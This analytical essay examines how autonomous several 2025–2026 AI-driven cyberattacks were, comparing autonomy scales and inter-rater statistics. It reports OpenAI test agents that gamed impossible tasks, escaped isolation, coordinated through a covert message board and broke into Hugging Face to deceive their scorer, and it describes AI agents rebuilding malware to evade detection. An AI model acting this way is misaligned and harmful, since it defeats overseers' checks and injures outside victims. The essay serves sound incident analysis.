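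Much of the 2012 task force's criticism was about how military organisations planned and bought equipment. They had turned the levels into development plans, as though each new vehicle should reach a higher number than the last. The task force thought this drew attention to the computer and away from how people would work with it. The resulting systems coped badly with surprises and needed extra staff. This objection does not apply to grading a finished attack, because the investigator isn't recommending that anyone build a more automated one.

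Bradshaw and colleagues also criticise the assumption that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. A household robot may do the cleaning, but someone now has to set its goals and check its progress. Designers who expect automation only to remove human work will plan badly. Investigators can record the new work, such as checking an agent's findings, because it has already happened.

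Jamieson and Skraaning's main complaint is that levels of automation don't help designers with the questions they face. While helping to plan highly automated nuclear plants, they had to consider whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels.

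Oil engineers reached a similar conclusion. At a workshop on automated drilling in September 2014, the software architect Clinton Chapman said that a technical group had considered two of the ten-level scales over five or six meetings. When he asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, nobody said yes.

Even Sheridan doubted that choosing the right division of work could become a science. EE World quotes his view that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. An investigator who shares his doubt can still use the levels, because recording that a person approved a step doesn't depend on whether requiring approval was good design.

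### Do higher levels make failures worse?

Designers would have good reason to keep the levels if the levels predicted how well people perform. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later described the work in a 2020 reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA, or degree of automation, covers both how many functions a system automates and how far it automates them.

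Each study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task. It also had to measure performance after the automation unexpectedly failed, situation awareness (how well people understood what was going on), or both. Some studies also measured workload.

More automation was associated with better performance and less work while the system functioned properly, but also with a loss of situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. These are the second and third functions of the 2000 model, so a scale that merges them would miss this boundary.

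The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Within a study, it compares every pair of automation levels:

τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

C is the number of pairs in which the more automated level had the higher outcome, and D is the number in which it had the lower one. P is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and Q is the number that differ in outcome. Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a study tests three levels, and performance is equal at the lower two and worse at the highest. Then tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −0.816.

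Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 studies had used participants other than students. They extracted the results for those four:

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, on a task outside their expertise | −0.816 | No value | 0 |
| Military personnel, in a futuristic scenario | 0 | No value | 0 |
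| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No value | No value |

The routine column shows no consistent benefit, and the last column shows no loss of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may predict performance on simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they see little evidence that the levels do so for complex work.

The table is also weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, because only the study of air traffic controllers has a value for performance after a failure. A small study can score 0 even if automation had a real effect, because the method ranks outcomes as different only if the difference is statistically significant.

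Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Situation awareness improved as the automation of procedures increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect properly, because the fault was in the plant's pressure relief system and the automation that helped the operators kept working. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern.

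Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of professionals in realistic settings, and they consider it an open question whether the analysis applies to such work. The nuclear experiment doesn't answer that question, because its automation kept working and the experiment therefore couldn't test what happens when automation fails.

This disagreement matters more for judging whether someone was watching a past attack and able to stop the agent than for judging who made the decisions. If the lumberjack effect holds for AI agents, an operator who leaves most choices to an agent will also be slower to notice when it goes wrong. An approval in the log would then be weaker evidence of human control than it appears, unless the record also shows what the operator knew at the time. For example, the operator could have judged a request that named the database and accounts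 involved, but not one that only asked for permission to continue.

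## Do newer autonomy scales classify real cases consistently?

The older scales described control rooms, cockpits and vehicles. Since 2025, researchers have written new ones for AI agents, and security specialists others for hacking tools and malware. Several of these scales go up to level 5, but they rank different things, so a 3 on one can correspond to a 2 or a 4 on another.

### What each scale puts in order

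Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) ranks them by how much they can do without their principal, the person they work for. Its levels, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, adapt those for self-driving cars. Mayoral-Vilches ranks security tools by which of four steps they carry out alone: planning, scanning for flaws, exploiting them, and mitigating them with fixes or other countermeasures.

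| Level | The user's role | Tasks the AI does alone | Security steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Not used | None, and the person has no tools either |
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | One automated task | None; a person makes every decision and uses manual tools |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Planning; a person carries out the plan |
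| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and direction | Most tasks, with the principal deciding critical points | Planning, scanning and exploiting |
| 4 | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off serious actions | All tasks, but only in certain circumstances | All four, with human oversight |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch or shut the agent down | All tasks, without oversight | All four, in all conditions, without oversight |

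The last two levels of the security scale cover the same four steps and differ only in oversight. Mayoral-Vilches wrote in 2025 that no level 5 system existed, and holds that a system is not level 5 if a person can veto it at any point.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a four-level scale that grades a system's permission to act. At the lowest level, the system may only recommend actions. At the next three, it may act once a person approves, act unless a person stops it, or act with no human involvement. Lassiter and Bent's survey also includes this scale.

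Asking for help at the right moment raises an agent's rank on Reuth Mirsky's autonomy scale, whereas needing a user's help lowers it on Feng and colleagues' scale. As *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains, an agent reaches Mirsky's level 3 only if it can recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in that study sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but they rank at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

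For malware, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future grades attackers' use of AI with a maturity model. Its *AI Malware* puts most cases seen so far at levels 1 to 3 ("Experimenting" to "Optimizing"), below fully automated campaigns. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses a yes-or-no test instead of levels. A system counts as an autonomous cyber weapon if it selects targets from a set and chooses its actions against them without real-time human approval, within limits that a state has authorised.

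A scale can also have too few levels to be useful. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) rates 47 offensive AI systems and puts 39 of them, or 83 percent, at level 3, the highest level in its results. The rating separates those 39 from most defensive systems, which spread across levels 0 to 2, but it doesn't distinguish them from one another.

### Design, capability, permission or event

The scales also differ in what a level describes. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision, so a developer can give the same model a level 1 or a level 5 role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels describe what a system can do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) also bases levels on capability, defining an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of tasks on which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. If an agent succeeds at 95 percent of the simplest tasks,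 80 percent of the next class and 55 percent of the one after, its level is 2 with a threshold of 75 percent and 3 with a threshold of 50 percent.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by researchers at ExxonMobil, ranks one of the company's agents separately for capability and autonomy. The agent has level 4 of 5 capability because it finds gaps in drilling data, works out their cause and starts the repair. The company allows it only level 3 autonomy, with a supervisor approving consequential steps, because a bad repair job could corrupt other data. The company could also run the same agent at level 2, where it would only recommend repairs.

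The "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose makes it hard to separate an agent's design from its capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls short of a threshold, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. Its level reflects the least help it needed to pass. A better model in the same software would need less help and earn a higher level, even though the developer had made no new decision about autonomy. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much user involvement its design requires.

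Someone classifying an attack needs a level for the event, and the product's level is a poor substitute. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the user-role scale to 30 commercial agents and found that most covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from 2 to 4, and the Perplexity Comet browser from 4 to 5. HubSpot's business agents ranked at 1 to 3 while a customer was setting them up, and at 5 once they were running on automatic triggers. Similarly, people could be closely involved in building an attack scaffold and nearly absent when it runs.

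### One number or several

Huang and colleagues' objection to giving unmanned vehicles a single autonomy level also applies to AI agents. Lassiter and Bent divide "agenticness" (how far a system behaves like an agent) into five dimensions: interaction with its environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. If each dimension had five grades, there would be 3,125 possible profiles but only 21 possible totals, so a single summed score would hide most of the differences between profiles.

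Other researchers separate autonomy from properties that people often confuse with it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses two axes with five levels each. Autonomy is how little human involvement an agent requires, and agency is what it can do and what information it can reach. Feng and colleagues' agent with only a calculator would be high on autonomy and low on agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place autonomy beside efficacy, goal complexity and generality in an "agentic profile", so their five autonomy levels were not meant to describe an agent completely.

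The case for a coarse rank is mostly practical. The ExxonMobil researchers point out that lawyers and risk managers join engineers in autonomy reviews, and that people may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. Five levels have worked for their company. A coarse rank could also be useful in liability law. *Levels of Autonomy*, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, draws on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to propose a preliminary set of levels that would help assign responsibility when an agent causes harm. A court would find it easier to apply a rule that begins at level 4 than one that depends on five separate grades.

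This argument supports publishing a rank alongside a profile, but not in place of one, because readers can work out the rank from the profile and the scale's rules but can't do the reverse. The argument also matters less for a database of attacks than for a company that reviews hundreds of products, because an investigator has usually already spent weeks on each attack.

### Three cases on five scales

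The placements in this table are this reference's own, made from the published facts about each case. They are based on what happened, not on what the AI could have done or what its developer intended. A range means different parts of the case fit different levels.

| What the scale ranks | GTG-1002 | Breach of Mexican agencies | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's role (1–5) | 3–4 | 1–3 | 5 |
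| Tasks the AI does alone (1–5) | 3 | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Security steps (0–5) | 3 | 1–3 | 3 |
| Permission to act (OECD) | Approval needed at gates; little or none between them | Approval needed for some commands, given in advance for others | Nobody approved the break-in |
| Autonomous cyber weapon? | No | No | No |
| Missing fact that would narrow the range | Whether operators redirected Claude between approvals | How many of the 1,088 prompts gave detailed instructions | Whether anyone was watching and could have stopped the agents |

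The scales agree best on GTG-1002. It closely fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3, since Claude did most of the work and people made the critical decisions. On the user-role scale, the operators were approvers if they did little more than answer Claude's requests, and consultants if they also told it which findings to pursue or drop. They had to check for invented results, which suggests they were at least partly consultants.

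The Mexican breach spans more levels because the attacker worked in several ways. Some prompts set a broad task and left the design to Claude, and Claude once copied a file of scrambled passwords without being asked. But the attacker also broke into several organisations by hand, which is level 1 on the security scale. Rating the whole breach as level 2 would not accurately describe either kind of work.

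OpenAI's case reaches 5 on the user-role scale because nobody directed or approved the break-in at Hugging Face. Feng and colleagues suggest that a level 5 agent may be justifiable in a closed environment that keeps its actions from affecting the outside world. OpenAI's system was supposed to be in such an environment but got out. That escape made the incident serious, but the scale doesn't measure it. An agent that stayed inside all night and finished its task would also rank at 5.

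The security scale puts OpenAI's case no higher than the other two. Level 4 requires a system to mitigate flaws, and an attacker has no reason to fix the flaws it exploits. Counting the steps therefore limits every attack to level 3, regardless of human oversight. An investigator could drop mitigation from the list of steps, but then levels 3 to 5 would differ only in human oversight, and OpenAI's case would move to 4 or 5.

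The cyber weapon test also fails to distinguish between the cases. People chose the targets in GTG-1002 and directed the Mexican breach, so neither meets the definition. OpenAI's system chose its own actions, but it was not operating under a state's authorisation, so it does not meet the definition either, however little human control there was.

The user-role and task scales both rank the Mexican breach lowest and OpenAI's case highest, although the ranges for the Mexican breach and GTG-1002 touch. This is weak evidence that the scales measure related things, because two random orderings of three cases would match one time in six.

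A database that allows only one level per case needs a rule for choosing that level when a case spans several, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the choice of scale. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that run computer services, assigns levels by the strongest behaviour a system performs without a new human decision. On the OECD scale, this rule would put GTG-1002 near the top if Claude created the hidden database account without instructions or supervision. Classifying the case by its most important decision, the approval of the attack, would put it on the second of the four levels.

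### How to test whether raters agree

Another careful reader might have chosen different levels. Researchers test for this by having two people rate the same cases separately and counting how often they agree. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so they often report Cohen's kappa, which measures the agreement beyond it:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

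Suppose two analysts each rate 100 incidents at level 3, 4 or 5. The first puts 60 at level 3, 20 at level 4 and 20 at level 5, and the second puts 50, 30 and 20. If their ratings were unrelated, both would be expected to choose level 3 in 30 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.5), level 4 in 6 percent and level 5 in 4 percent. They would therefore agree on 40 percent of incidents by chance. If they agree on 70 percent, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

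Two raters can agree on most cases and still have a modest kappa if most cases get the same label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. Chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. If both raters pass everything, kappa is undefined because the ratings don't vary. Incident reports could easily have this problem, since companies are most likely to publicise the attacks that look most autonomous.

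Plain kappa also treats a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted versions count larger disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. In *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates methods of governing AI on a four-point scale, two raters agreed on five of seven methods and were one point apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. Agreement on one more method would have raised the quadratic figure to 0.87.

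Quadratic weights assume that neighbouring levels are equally far apart, which is doubtful for autonomy. On the security scale, moving from 3 to 4 adds a kind of work, while moving from 4 to 5 removes human oversight. With only a handful of cases, it is most useful to publish every rating from both raters, along with the kind of kappa they chose in advance.

Raters may also disagree about which moments in a log matter. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) had three annotators use the same rubric to mark which of 56 agent actions called for intervention. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. The kappas for the three pairs were 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18. Percent agreement makes the best pair look much more consistent. Those two annotators agreed on 86 percent of the actions (both marked three and neither marked 45), but chance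 would have produced 78 percent agreement.

That experiment was about where a person ought to step in, which is more a matter of opinion than whether one did. It still suggests that two analysts compiling a decision profile may choose different decisions to grade.

Staufer and colleagues checked their index less rigorously. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7 percent. But the fields included release dates and prices, and approving a colleague's answer is easier than reaching the same one independently. The ExxonMobil researchers leave to future work how much judgments of autonomy level vary.

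### Scoring autonomy from code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) proposed judging an agent's autonomy from its scaffold, without running the agent. They tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which can handle more than two raters.

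| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | The developer fixes how agents interact | Agents can interact without limit | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |
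| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |

The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. The average of the five separate kappas is lower, at 0.54. Pooling probably raised the result because the attributes had different typical ratings, which reduces the agreement expected by chance. With only ten applications, changing a few ratings could also shift any of these figures a lot.

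The raters did fairly well on human involvement because AutoGen has a setting for whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating on this attribute. Actions were harder to rate because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, and the raters had to work out what those tools and frameworks allowed.

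Even a clear setting can mislead, because one agent in an application may talk to the user while several others do most of the work without any human input. Cihon and colleagues also raise the problem of how to compare an agent that needs approval after each mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. This can't be settled from the code alone, and they suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

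If investigators recover an attacker's scaffold, this method could answer some of the questions that the published accounts leave open. GTG-1002's code would show which transitions between phases followed fixed rules and where Claude had to wait for approval. Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses how the user and agent interact. The code would not show how carefully the operators read each approval request or how often they rewrote Claude's plans.

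Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when an agent runs. A reviewer who read the code for OpenAI's July test might have rated its environment restricted, because the system was not supposed to reach outside computers.

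## Were the attacks reported as fully autonomous really so?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that an AI had carried out from end to end. In April, Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, said only that fully agentic, mass-scale attacks were not yet common, as Mitchell reported in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (2026). Her statement did not rule out a few such attacks, or smaller ones.

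Between July and November, accounts of several operations seemed to describe greater autonomy. To compare them, an investigator can ask who chose the target, who supplied the access and infrastructure, who carried out the steps and who took the result. AI carried out many or most of the steps in every operation, so the operations differ mainly in the answers to the other three questions.

An agent always runs on somebody's computers, using a model that somebody pays for or steals access to. If full autonomy required an agent to provide all of this itself, no attack so far would qualify. Investigators should still record what people supplied, because it can range from a server that takes a few minutes to rent to a working password for the victim's database, and obtaining that password may be most of the break-in.

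### JadePuffer

In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) presented Sysdig's case as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model had driven from end to end. The agent got in through a public server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched that server for passwords and scanned the internal network. It then attacked the real target, a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

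There is strong evidence that an AI carried out these steps. Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct pieces of attack code, many with comments explaining why a step was worth taking. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once. The agent also adapted to failures. When it couldn't log in to an administrator account it had created, it took 12 seconds to try a default password and prepare a simpler one of its own. Nineteen seconds later it replaced the faulty account with one that worked. A person could hardly have read the error, found the cause and written the 15-line correction in that time.

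The speed of these corrections shows who wrote the code, but not who started the agent or gave it its objective. Clark mentions sessions weeks apart, so a person or a timer must have started the agent more than once.

Sysdig's report implied a human operator from the beginning. Clark classes JadePuffer as an "agentic threat actor", which he defines as an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent. But he uses the name JadePuffer for both the operator and the agent, so readers can easily overlook the person. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, objected within days that a human was still directing the model. Clark later told CyberScoop that a person had directed the operation, picked the victim and supplied the servers, which supports Walton's objection.

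The biggest gap in the technical claim is the unknown source of the database server's password. The agent logged in to the server's most powerful account, but Sysdig did not see how it got the credentials. The agent may have found them somewhere Sysdig couldn't see, or the operator may have obtained them separately and supplied them. In the second case, a person did the hardest part of breaking into the real target, so "end to end" would be a much less accurate description, even though the agent's later work would be the same.

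It is also unclear whether anyone could have profited. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying, though the key may have survived in the operator's logs, since the agent evidently received the output of its own programs. The agent also wrote in its code that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

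The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. It is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions. Clark suggests that the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, or that the operator may have given the agent a real wallet that happens to match the example. Sysdig can't tell which, because it never saw the agent's instructions.

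If the model made up the address, probably nobody checked the note before the agent posted it, since a criminal who read it would have noticed that the money was going to someone else. The mistake would then be evidence of autonomy. Walton took the operation's failings as signs of an unskilled operator, which is compatible with this explanation because an unskilled operator is also more likely to let an agent run unsupervised.

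"End to end" therefore fairly describes the technical work on the first server and everything the agent did after logging in to the second. But the agent did not choose the victim, and it has not been shown to have obtained the password itself.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents on 8 July.

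The test's developers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible, because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from a shared repository, and one agent used the repository to set up a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

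The agents worked out how to generate valid flags within hours of the board's creation. They assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring system worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented a check on how flags were obtained, so the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

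The agents chose Hugging Face as their target themselves, and their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI supplied the computers, the models and the original goal of passing the test. It had also told the agents to hack something, although not Hugging Face.

The instructions the agents received during the operation came from one another. One agent, which METR identifies as PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, sometimes through other agents. The agents also developed conventions for telling each other to hold, stop or veto an action.

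How autonomous an operation appears depends on whether an investigator examines one agent or the whole group. An agent whose log contains orders, corrections and vetoes can look closely supervised even if they all came from other agents and no person directed the group. An investigator who counts interventions therefore has to trace each one back to its source.

#### A criminal's agent with a chosen victim

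Suppose a criminal names a company and an agent does everything else, including finding a security flaw, breaking in and collecting the ransom. Was the Hugging Face attack more autonomous than that?

AI carried out essentially all of the actions in both operations, so they are equal by action share. People set the final goal in both, a passing score in one and money in the other. The operations differ in who chose the victim, which may be only one decision among thousands but determines who gets hurt. The OpenAI agents had a larger part in that choice and at least as large a part in everything else, so their operation was more autonomous.

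The first of two reasonable objections is that the agents hardly chose a victim the way a criminal does. They were looking for information about the scoring system and expected to find it at Hugging Face, so their choice was narrower than that of a burglar picking one house from a whole street. But they still made a choice, and no person made it for them.

The other objection is that OpenAI created the conditions for the attack. It ran a hacking test that included some impossible tasks, and one of the models it used was an internal model that it calls highly persistent. These choices matter a great deal for deciding who was responsible but less for judging autonomy, because setting up a situation in which an agent might attack somebody is different from telling it whom to attack.

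The agents' lack of permission shouldn't raise the autonomy rating either. If OpenAI had told them to break in anywhere they liked, they would have made the same decisions with the same freedom. The attack would have been just as autonomous, but the agents would not have exceeded their instructions.

How the attack ended also doesn't show whether anyone was in control. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. A person may have stopped them, or they may have reached a limit someone set before the test began.

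### Anthropic's September cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the attackers had taken. Anthropic therefore did not claim that these operations were fully autonomous. It chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show that most misuse of Claude follows this pattern.

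Anthropic tries to assess "uplift", or how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an attack, rather than giving percentages. This is closer to measuring AI's contribution to the outcome than measuring its autonomy. Anthropic also makes two statements about who did the work, but both are narrower than they first appear.

#### GTG-20006

Anthropic links the group it calls GTG-20006 to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. Anthropic writes that the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the "skills" behind the automated workflows. Skills are stored instructions that Claude Code follows for a particular kind of task.

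That statement appears in a passage about phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access. The workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the hosting, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. Elsewhere, Anthropic writes that Claude carried out parts of the intrusions "under the actor's direction", so it would be wrong to conclude that the operator did little besides refine workflows throughout the campaign.

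Even for the phishing, a small number of interventions can hide a lot of human influence. If an operator rewrites the instructions for choosing whom to email, an investigator would count one intervention, although that edit may affect thousands of later messages. Edits to stored instructions should therefore be counted separately from prompts that deal with a single step.

The choice of targets was also partly automated. The group used AI to search public sources and build lists of people to phish. If people decided to go after Ukrainian officials and AI then found the individual officials, both had a part in choosing the targets. Investigators need to record separately who chose the kind of victim and who chose each victim.

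One part of the operation ran in a loop that needed no approval at each turn. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malicious software. When a product detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the software until the product no longer did. The agents had to work out what to change each time rather than follow a fixed procedure, but people had chosen the goal and the test for success. Anthropic adds that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detection faster than defenders can develop it. That qualifier suggests that Anthropic has not measured how often the loop did so.

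#### The ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let their holder act as a user who has already signed in. Anthropic writes that AI agents did "nearly all of the work".

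Anthropic doesn't make clear whether "the work" means the 34 hours of copying or the whole breach. This matters because copying tokens is repetitive, and an ordinary script could have done much of it at the average rate of about one set a minute, once somebody had found the tokens and worked out how to extract them. If AI agents did those steps too, the breach was much closer to autonomous.

Other affiliates used AI differently. In an attack on another software provider, Claude helped the attacker understand the programming interfaces and build tools for exporting data in bulk, which sounds more like assistance than autonomy. An operator called frkoo ran ten rented servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords left in the code. That system relied on TruffleHog, a standard scanning tool. Together with a second system for collecting credentials, it provided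 the initial access for most of the breaches that Anthropic linked to frkoo. Much of the access therefore came from automation, which may not have involved an AI making decisions.

People also carried out the final stage, extortion. In the attack on a technology provider, the operators posted stolen data on a public website to pressure the company into paying. We therefore can't safely assume that the "nearly all" in Anthropic's description covers the extortion or applies to the affiliates as a group.

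### What exploit_agent automated

Google announced its case on 16 November 2026 in two publications. The full quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), has a subtitle about agentic activity crossing "a significant threshold". The shorter post has a much bolder headline, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

News reports varied too. Otto wrote that Google's analysts believed AI had run the attack with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. He quotes Google making a narrower claim, that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, wrote that the system could attempt to exploit weaknesses without a hacker directing each step. An operator who gave occasional directions would fit Matthews's description but not Otto's.

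Google's wording, discovery and exploitation, covers searching for a flaw and breaking in, but not choosing the victims, moving through their networks or using the stolen data. Because exploit_agent worked from published security fixes, the software's makers already knew about the flaws, but the system still had to identify them and work out how to attack them.

Google's researchers did find evidence of those later stages. The attackers' server held data from victims, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing hidden programs that give an attacker remote control. One script removed the hidden programs of rival attackers. But the scripts' presence on the server does not show whether exploit_agent launched them itself after breaking in or a person ran them by hand.

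A person clearly set up the system. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a Russian comment in the configuration file with an instruction for the user to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat". Human setup is consistent with Google's claim, which is about what happened once the system was running.

Whether a person chose the targets is less clear. Judging by their data, the victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education. A system that attacked every unpatched website it could find would probably have had more varied victims, so the operator may have given it a list or told it to concentrate on France. Alternatively, French sites in those sectors may often have used the software that the system had learned to attack. Discovery and exploitation would be fully automated in either case,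 but in the first a person would have chosen the kind of victim.

Google has not disclosed how many organisations the system broke into, according to Matthews. The stolen data shows that the attackers had some successes, but not whether exploit_agent was responsible for them. Its attacks may have failed, as automatically written ones often do. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were fixed on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them.

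The other tools in Google's report did less on their own. Attackers used CAIRN, an open-source multi-agent system, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another group used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia for security flaws. Riley says such systems automate separate steps of an intrusion, so exploit_agent appears to be an exception even among the cases Google chose to publish.

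#### Was it the first?

Whether Google's claim to a first holds depends on its wording. In September, two months after Sysdig's announcement, Google had said that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in the wild. It may have excluded JadePuffer because a person picked the victim, or may have meant only attacks that its own researchers had observed.

News reports also word that denial differently. eSecurity Planet wrote in September that Google had not seen a fully autonomous "end-to-end attack", while Riley, looking back in November, wrote that it had not seen fully autonomous "attack pipelines". The November case clearly changes the answer for a pipeline that finds and exploits flaws, but it is less clear that it does so for an end-to-end attack, since that would also require evidence about what happened after the break-in.

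The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had already broken into a real company without a person directing them. Google's claim can still be correct because it concerns "threat actors", the security term for people or groups that attack others deliberately, and OpenAI was not one.

### Which case was the most autonomous?

| Case | Who chose the target? | Who supplied access and infrastructure? | Who carried out the steps? | Who took the result? |
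|---|---|---|---|---|
| JadePuffer | A person | A person supplied servers; the source of the database password is unknown | AI | Possibly nobody |
| Hugging Face | AI agents | OpenAI supplied the computers; the agents found their own way in | AI agents | AI agents, for use in the test |
| GTG-20006 | People chose the kind of target; AI helped build the lists | AI set up domains and hosting for the phishing | AI, partly under direction | People, for espionage |
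| ShinyHunters affiliate (token theft) | Probably people | Unclear | AI agents did "nearly all of the work" | People |
| exploit_agent | Unclear, but possibly people | A person set up the system; AI wrote the exploits | AI up to the break-in; unclear afterwards | Unclear |

The Hugging Face attack has the strongest claim to full autonomy. It is the only attack in which AI is known to have chosen the organisation to attack, carried out the steps and used the result. It would still not count as fully autonomous if the AI also had to set its own final goal, because the agents were trying to pass an exam that people had given them.

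JadePuffer and exploit_agent can't be ranked by autonomy. exploit_agent worked out itself which flaws to attack, while JadePuffer relied on known flaws. But Sysdig traced the actions of JadePuffer's agent inside a victim's systems up to the ransom note, and Google has not shown that exploit_agent did anything after breaking in.

These cases don't show autonomy rising steadily over the year. The operation with the least human direction took place in July and was an accident during a test. Among the deliberate attacks, the one Google announced last covers fewer confirmed stages than the one Sysdig announced more than four months earlier.

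## What evidence can confirm or refute a claim about autonomy?

Most gaps in the accounts of JadePuffer and exploit_agent exist because the investigators saw only part of each operation. For example, Sysdig never saw the JadePuffer agent's instructions, so it could not tell whether the operator had supplied the database password.

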